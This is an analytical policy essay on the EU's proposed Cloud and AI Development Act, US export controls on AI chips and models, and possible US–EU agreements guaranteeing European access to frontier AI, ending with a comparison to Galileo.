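The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and make public authorities less dependent on foreign providers. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) notes that the proposal's definition of cloud services includes remotely hosted AI systems, so the Act could cover a ministry's chatbot as well as its file storage.

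The proposal would create four "assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions for each.

| Level | Main conditions | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider is established in the EU and normally keeps its equipment and customers' data there; it assesses itself | Yes |
| 2 | An outside auditor also checks that foreign owners and governments cannot read the data or disrupt the service | Perhaps |
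| 3 | The provider is free of foreign control and its staff are EU citizens | Only if the Commission approves its home country |
| 4 | The strictest conditions, for the most critical public work, such as defence | Very unlikely |

Within a year of the law taking effect, member states would have to identify public activities that help preserve public order and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. They would then have up to 12 months to move any service that didn't meet the chosen level. Other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. Private companies in critical sectors, including banks, could make similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them compulsory if circumstances justified it.

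Level 2 is hard to interpret. An American-owned provider would have to show that it had prevented a foreign government from disrupting the service. No company whose parent must obey BIS could meet that requirement if it is read literally, but a lenient auditor might accept a European subsidiary with its own staff and a copy of the software. The provider must also show that its owner cannot make it apply foreign embargoes unless they are legitimate under EU or national law, a condition that resembles the Blocking Statute.

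The proposal would let customers seek compensation from a provider that broke these obligations. A tax office might then have a claim if a level 2 provider cut it off on American orders, which would be a large improvement on the standard contracts. The provider would probably still obey the orders, but it would have a reason to separate its European business properly beforehand.

The Commission could approve a foreign country's providers for level 3 only if that country had no measures to force them to disrupt a service or to impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. After June 2026, the United States would struggle to meet either condition. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, wants to prevent a "kill switch" and expects American companies to have difficulty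 reaching level 3.

None of the levels covers hardware. A French provider could therefore earn a high rating while running entirely on Nvidia chips, even though BIS could stop its next delivery. A hardware test would have revealed this dependence, but hardly any provider of frontier computing power could have passed it.

The Cloud and AI Development Act is still some way from becoming law. The European Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated a week later, still describes it as a proposal. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the sovereignty rules will be among the main disputes between Parliament and the member states. Before publishing the proposal, the Commission was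 aiming for adoption at the end of 2027. On that timetable, public bodies could still be moving their services at the end of 2029.

### Would excluding American providers make Europe safer?

Supporters of the Act can point to the shutdown of Fable 5, which came nine days after the Commission presented the Act. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* calls the timing "instructive", because the shutdown demonstrated a dependence that officials had warned about. Public contracts could also give European providers the steady income they need to invest. Their share of their home market is so small that they are unlikely to build large AI clusters without new customers.

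The American technology industry sees the proposal as protectionism. One association called it a "progressive market shutdown", according to FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026), but a Euractiv article described the same provisions as "keen to keep Americans on side".

ICLE makes the most detailed argument against exclusion, in a paper written shortly before the proposal came out. It argues that Europe cannot quickly replace American supply, because advanced chips and memory will be scarce until at least 2027 and large buyers have already reserved much of the best capacity. A ban would therefore hurt European users more than the American companies it excluded, and users who gave up American models for fear of losing them would bring about that loss themselves.

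The June shutdown made Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days, or about 5% of a year. A ministry that uses it to review old software would still be much better off than if it never had the model. An emergency call centre could not accept an 18-day failure, so it would be better served by a weaker system that never stops. A future ban might last much longer, or come during a dispute in which Washington wanted something from Europe.

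ICLE says that the gap between the best models and the rest is widening, and cites Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose nearly fivefold in a few months and passed $44 billion in spring 2026. Revenue shows how much customers will pay for the best model, but not how far behind the others are. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap on cyber tasks is real but narrowing. If they are right, doing without American models will become less of a disadvantage, though a bank or ministry that lost access today would still be worse off.

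The Commission's proposal is also milder than the ban that ICLE feared. In March, 25 heads of European cloud companies had asked for ownership rules and a reserved share of public contracts. The proposal leaves private companies free to choose, and it lets public authorities depart from the levels when no adequate alternative exists or the cost would be disproportionate. A ministry that needed a frontier model to find vulnerabilities could probably use that exception, at least until a European provider offered something comparable.

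Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, object instead that the Act would change too little. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, where American providers can qualify easily, and level 2 would still allow "sovereign" clouds that involve them. Warso and Irion want the assessments to cover critical hardware, and public authorities to use several providers by default.

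Using several providers is probably the most useful of these ideas against a sudden cut, provided they do not all depend on the same American model. Parliament could add a condition that many banks already face under DORA. A public authority could use the best American model for work that can wait, as long as it had a recently tested replacement outside American control.

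## Could a US–EU agreement on trusted access settle the conflict?

An agreement could settle routine questions, such as which European companies may use restricted chips and models and what they must prove first. It probably couldn't stop a US president from cutting off access in what he considers an emergency. The two sides have endorsed several statements on AI since 2025, but none obliges the United States to supply anything. The last time Washington formally ranked its allies by trust, it placed some EU members above others.

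### Ten member states in, seventeen out

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most capable closed models, to any country, but relaxed the requirement for some countries more than others. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that such exports carry some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer is approved and the country is an ally with strong export controls.

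CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers. The 18 countries in the first tier could buy chips practically without limit. Most of the world was in the second, where each country had a fixed quota equal to 49,901 H100s until the end of 2027. A company there could also buy up to about 1,700 outside the quota, or apply for much more if it met strict security conditions and cut its ties to Chinese suppliers. The third tier was arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, whose applications BIS would normally refuse.

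Ten EU states were in the favoured group: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 were left out: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. CSIS infers that Washington wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement mirrored its own. That may explain some of the omissions, but Poland and the Baltic states are among America's keenest supporters in Europe. The quotas also took no account of population, so Malta could have had as many chips as Poland, which has more than 60 times as many people.

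The split conflicted with the single market because EU law lets goods and companies cross internal borders freely. A dealer in Leipzig could have sold a server to a buyer in Dresden without a licence, but a sale to Wrocław in Poland would have been a reexport to a second-tier country. Under EU law, a Polish company may set up a data centre in Germany on the same terms as a German one, but the American rule would have treated it less favourably because its headquarters were in Poland. Two of the seven "AI Factories" that the EU had chosen for public funding a month earlier were in Greece and Luxembourg, which were outside the favoured group.

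The rule also encouraged governments in its second tier to give the US their own assurances, although the EU sets trade policy for its members. The Commission objected as soon as BIS announced the rule, and argued that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits.

BIS could reply that free movement makes the weakest national authority a danger to everyone. That is a fair concern, but the tiers dealt with it badly. To keep German chips out of Bulgaria, Germany would have had to police a border that the EU had abolished for such shipments. If it didn't, the Bulgarian quota would have had little effect.

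### Eighteen months of relying on a press release

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Under Secretary Kessler told BIS not to enforce it, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that he intended to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and adds that new restrictions could give Washington leverage in trade negotiations.

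The promised replacement did not appear for a long time. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement that the Diffusion Rule would not be enforced was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. On 19 November 2026, BIS removed most of it, including the country tiers and quotas (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026).

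For 18 months, a Polish importer had only an official's assurance that BIS would not apply a rule it had not yet repealed. BIS does not seem to have penalised anyone for relying on that assurance, but a bank asked to finance a large data centre in Warsaw might have wanted a firmer commitment.

### What the two sides have agreed since

| Arrangement | What the US offers | What the Europeans offer | Legal force and status |
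|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US Joint Statement, August 2025 | To try to ease chip exports once European security requirements are in place | To buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and align those requirements with American ones | Political commitment; the sides still disagree about export rules |
| Trusted-partner talks, June 2026 | Privileged access to the newest models | Nothing announced | No published scheme |
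| AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | To work towards wider access to computing power | Signatories support "pro-growth" regulation | Statement of intent with 35 signatories |
| Pax Silica Declaration, which the EU signed in June 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains | The same | Not legally binding |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Cooperation on protecting technology and infrastructure | The same, if they sign | No common control list; ten first signatories, none from the EU |

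The Joint Statement came out of tariff negotiations. By CSIS's estimate, 50,000 H100s cost about $1.25 billion, so $40 billion would buy 1.6 million, or 32 times the quota that the Diffusion Rule gave Poland. Newer chips cost more, so the real number would be lower. The Commission cannot deliver the $40 billion in purchases by itself, because companies and computing centres place the orders. The American commitment is even weaker, since Washington promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" exports, and only after Europe had acted. The dispute over the MATCH Act suggests that the two sides mean different things by aligned security requirements.

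Lutnick's trusted-partner idea is closer to what European users of AI models want. He discussed it with European diplomats on the sidelines of the G7 summit, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU en VS bespreken toegangsregeling tot geavanceerde AI, meldt FT* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The partners could be countries or companies, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters report. The choice matters to Europeans because, if Washington approved companies one by one, it could admit a German bank and exclude its Slovak competitor without publishing a list of countries.

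The AI Opportunity Partnership is broader and vaguer. Its signatories "intend to work together" to expand access to computing power, according to the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) goes further than the text by describing the partnership as committing nations to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which the text never mentions. A government could support the partnership while keeping the AI Act, but American officials could still cite it when complaining about the Act.

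The partnership is part of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy and chips. Seven countries signed its original declaration in December 2025. Several EU governments joined separately before the Commission signed for the Union, as Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* recounts, and this added to the pressure on Brussels to join. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that membership will improve coordination among allies and contribute to European technological sovereignty. France, however, described the alliance as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's summary of a Euronews report.

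In November 2026 Washington tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU governments objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate. The United States and nine partners, none of them in the EU, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. It creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

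The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the declaration on AI supply chain security within days, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still described it as an agreement among ten nations. Signing would not give the Europeans a right to any chip or model.

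### A precedent in American arms law

The United States has given allies firmer promises before. In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to exempt Australia and Britain from most arms export licences once their controls were comparable to American ones. The exemption took effect in September 2024. Australia had to tighten its law first, and the department kept a list of technologies that still need a licence.

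Washington would probably want the same bargain with the EU, which would have to adopt comparable controls before it gained access, subject to a list of exclusions. The EU is harder to deal with than Australia because its members make trade rules jointly, but each of the 27 governments handles its own export licences and national security. Six parts of an agreement would need particular care.

### Who qualifies, and by what criteria

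The first is eligibility for the whole Union. BIS already trusts nearly all of it with other sensitive goods. Its list of close partners, to which exporters can send many controlled items without an individual licence, includes every EU state except Cyprus and Malta.

The US–EU agreement on medicines offers a model for dealing with the remaining doubts. In 2017 the two sides agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. The American regulator began with eight member states, assessed the others one at a time and had accepted all 28 by July 2019. For chips, all 27 member states could instead qualify at once, and BIS could ask for a review of any national authority that handled resales badly. Meanwhile, it could still exclude individual buyers.

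American officials would ask who is responsible when a chip reaches someone who isn't allowed to have it. The Commission can promise a common rule but not that national licensing officers will apply it well, so the member states would have to make commitments too. Those commitments affect how the EU can approve the agreement. A pure trade agreement needs a qualified majority of governments and the European Parliament's consent. If the agreement also covers national security, the member states normally have to join it themselves, and a single national parliament can hold up ratification. It would be quicker to put the chip rules in a trade agreement and intelligence sharing in a separate one.

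If the criteria were published, developers and customers would know in advance which models Washington might restrict. CEPA asks who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what evidence and through what process. An agreement could set a test, for example by requiring that any model that completes the British and American testers' simulated network attack in at least five of ten attempts be released to vetted users first. In July 2026 that rule would have covered the strongest closed models but not Kimi K3, and developers could have worked this out for themselves.

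No president would accept an agreement that allowed restrictions only for a fixed list of dangers. The agreement could let officials restrict a model for another serious reason, provided they gave the reason to European governments in writing. Officials could also keep the test questions secret and publish only the pass mark. The European Commission could help set criteria for commercial models, but member states would want to decide for their own armies and intelligence services.

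### Notice and protected users

A notice period would have given little protection in June 2026. Suppose the agreement required 90 days' notice before an ordinary withdrawal but let Washington act immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. Lutnick's controls lasted 18 days, so he could have imposed them all without breaking the agreement.

A list of protected users would have helped more. Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June by naming approved American organisations. An agreement could put European hospitals, power companies and cybersecurity agencies on such a list before a crisis, and let them keep using the model under supervision while everyone else waited. Member states could nominate them, because EU law already required each state to identify its critical organisations by July 2026. Washington could refuse a name only when the list was drawn up or revised.

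The larger weakness is in American law. BIS could write these terms into a licence exception, then revoke it at any time without consulting anyone. Putting the terms in a statute would be safer because BIS could not repeal it. Congress would probably let the president suspend them for national security, but it could require him to explain why within a fixed time, which might deter a hasty suspension but could not prevent it.

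### Checks and tests that both sides accept

The EU and the United States could recognise each other's customer checks, following the model of their customs authorities. Since 2012, each side has treated traders vetted by the other as lower risk at the border. BIS could accept European auditors' certificates showing where customers are headquartered. The United Arab Emirates has proposed a platform that would verify the location, control and authorised use of American AI chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. A European version could report the number of chips and the names of companies without including information about individuals.

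An agreement could also give companies the legal basis they now lack for routinely sending personal data to BIS, within limits. In 2017 the Court of Justice stopped the EU from concluding an agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data because parts of it violated fundamental rights. A clause giving BIS every customer's login records would probably fail for the same reason. BIS would want to keep its own inspections as a backstop and would have to arrange them with each national government.

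British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 together, which shows that shared model evaluations can work. The EU's AI Office could join them for new models, so that a developer would run one set of hacking tests for both sides. The EU and the United States have had an agreement to protect each other's classified information since 2007. It could cover secret test questions if the US government trusted the AI Office enough to share them.

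Each side would still decide what to do with the results. The Commission might accept a risk that BIS did not, or the other way round. National security services would also have to take part, because the AI Act does not cover systems built only for military or security use. These services may be more willing to share secrets with Washington than with one another.

### Hearing disputes

The United States is very unlikely to let foreign judges order it to supply a model it considers dangerous. Complaints could instead go to a joint committee that had to meet within, say, five days. If the committee could not resolve a complaint, independent experts could decide whether the United States had broken its promise. They could not order it to restore access, but if they found a breach, the EU could suspend one of its own commitments, such as part of its planned chip purchases.

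Even this would be a large concession for the United States, which insists that each country judges its own security interests. It has made a smaller concession on surveillance, where a presidential order set up a court to review Europeans' complaints, but a later president could abolish that court. The EU is also constrained, because the Court of Justice does not allow an outside tribunal to give binding interpretations of EU law. The experts could interpret the agreement but could not decide, for instance, whether a recall complied with the AI Act.

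### Alignment, autonomy or both

Europe already depends on American chips and models, so supporters of closer alignment argue that it may as well get something in return for cooperating. Von der Leyen told the G7 that both sides would benefit if Europeans could use the best models safely, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. Alignment would also answer the American complaint that European companies sell products American companies are not allowed to sell.

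An agreement would require more of some European countries than others. The Netherlands might have to give up control over ASML's exports, and Chinese customers that had turned to other suppliers might never return. The United States, however, could withdraw its concessions in a day. Smaller European countries near Russia may still find the agreement worthwhile because they also rely on American troops.

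Advocates of autonomy would rather spend the effort on European chips, models and clouds, which the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to encourage. No agreement can give a ministry the security of owning what it runs. But the cost of staying at the frontier, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, grows 2 to 3.5 times every year, which would make it 8 to 43 times as high in three years. Shamir points out that Meta was due to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore consider full independence unrealistic for all but a handful of countries. They think it is feasible to run models at home, but not to train them at the leaders' pace.

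Shamir wants Europe to build its own capacity while forming partnerships with American developers. He argues that computing power would give Europe something to bargain with. Anthropic had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent machines, and a developer that short of chips might value European data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise combine negotiated access guarantees with open-weight models and pooled European investment.

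One weakness of the bargaining argument is that a US order binds an American developer wherever its machines are. Hosting Claude in Finland would make a cut-off more expensive for Anthropic, which might then lobby harder against it, but Washington could still order one. The capacity is also some way off. EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reports that the EU expects to choose consortia in early 2027 to build up to seven AI "gigafactories".

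Combining the two is still the most sensible course. Europe could begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as shared tests and recognised customer checks. It should hold back permanent changes to its export rules until Washington has put the access terms into binding law. Otherwise it would be making those changes in return for a promise like the one Polish chip importers relied on for 18 months. The main danger is that an incomplete agreement would make governments feel safe enough to stop funding alternatives.

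### What Galileo suggests about promises of access

Europe faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. The American military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, causing position errors of up to about 100 metres. President Clinton then ended the practice and said the United States did not intend to resume it. European governments worried that a later president might reverse that decision, or switch off the signal over a region during a war, and planned their own system, Galileo.

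The United States first tried to dissuade the Europeans from building Galileo, their satellite navigation system. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to warn that Galileo's signals could interfere with a new military GPS signal. The State Department said in March 2002 that it saw no compelling need for the system. European transport ministers released €450 million for its development later that month. The American position then softened, and in June 2004 the two sides signed an agreement. The Europeans moved the disputed signal so that American forces could jam Galileo on a battlefield without jamming their own military GPS signal, and both sides agreed to make their civilian signals work together.

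The Europeans got those terms in an agreement reached more than twelve years before Galileo offered its first services in December 2016. Washington only had to believe they would finish it. This supports Shamir's view that Europe can gain influence by building, even if it remains behind for years.

AI would be a harder case, though. Galileo had cost more than €10 billion by 2020, under a tenth of what Meta planned to invest in 2026 alone. Galileo was also still useful when it opened after nearly 15 years of work, while a European model that took 15 years to match today's best ones would be too outdated to serve as a substitute. And because GPS broadcasts the same signal to everyone, Washington couldn't easily cut off one hospital in Lyon, whereas an AI developer can close that hospital's account in minutes.

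The agreement also took seven years to ratify. It covered the member states as well as the European Community, and the EU did not formally conclude it until December 2011. If an AI agreement took that long, the models it covered would be out of use by the time it was ratified.

The EU has itself withdrawn access from an ally. British companies helped build Galileo, but after Britain voted to leave the EU, the Commission shut them out of work on Galileo's encrypted government service. The EU had legal reasons, because its rules limited the most sensitive work to members. In November 2018 Britain gave up on using the service for defence. American officials can reasonably ask why they should guarantee Europeans permanent access to their most sensitive technology when the EU would not do so for Britain.

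The United States made its GPS promise much more credible in September 2007, when it announced that the next generation of satellites would not be able to deliberately degrade the civilian signal. It could make a similar commitment on AI by licensing developers to keep working copies of their models in data centres run by European companies. If BIS later barred foreigners from a new model, a European hospital could still use the copy already there. BIS might forbid its use, but it could not switch the machine off from Washington, and a European government could order the operator to keep it running.

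Developers would worry about theft, and American officials would almost certainly refuse for any model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. They might agree for a year-old model that several competitors had already matched. European users would still lose access to the newest model in a dispute, but their software would keep running.
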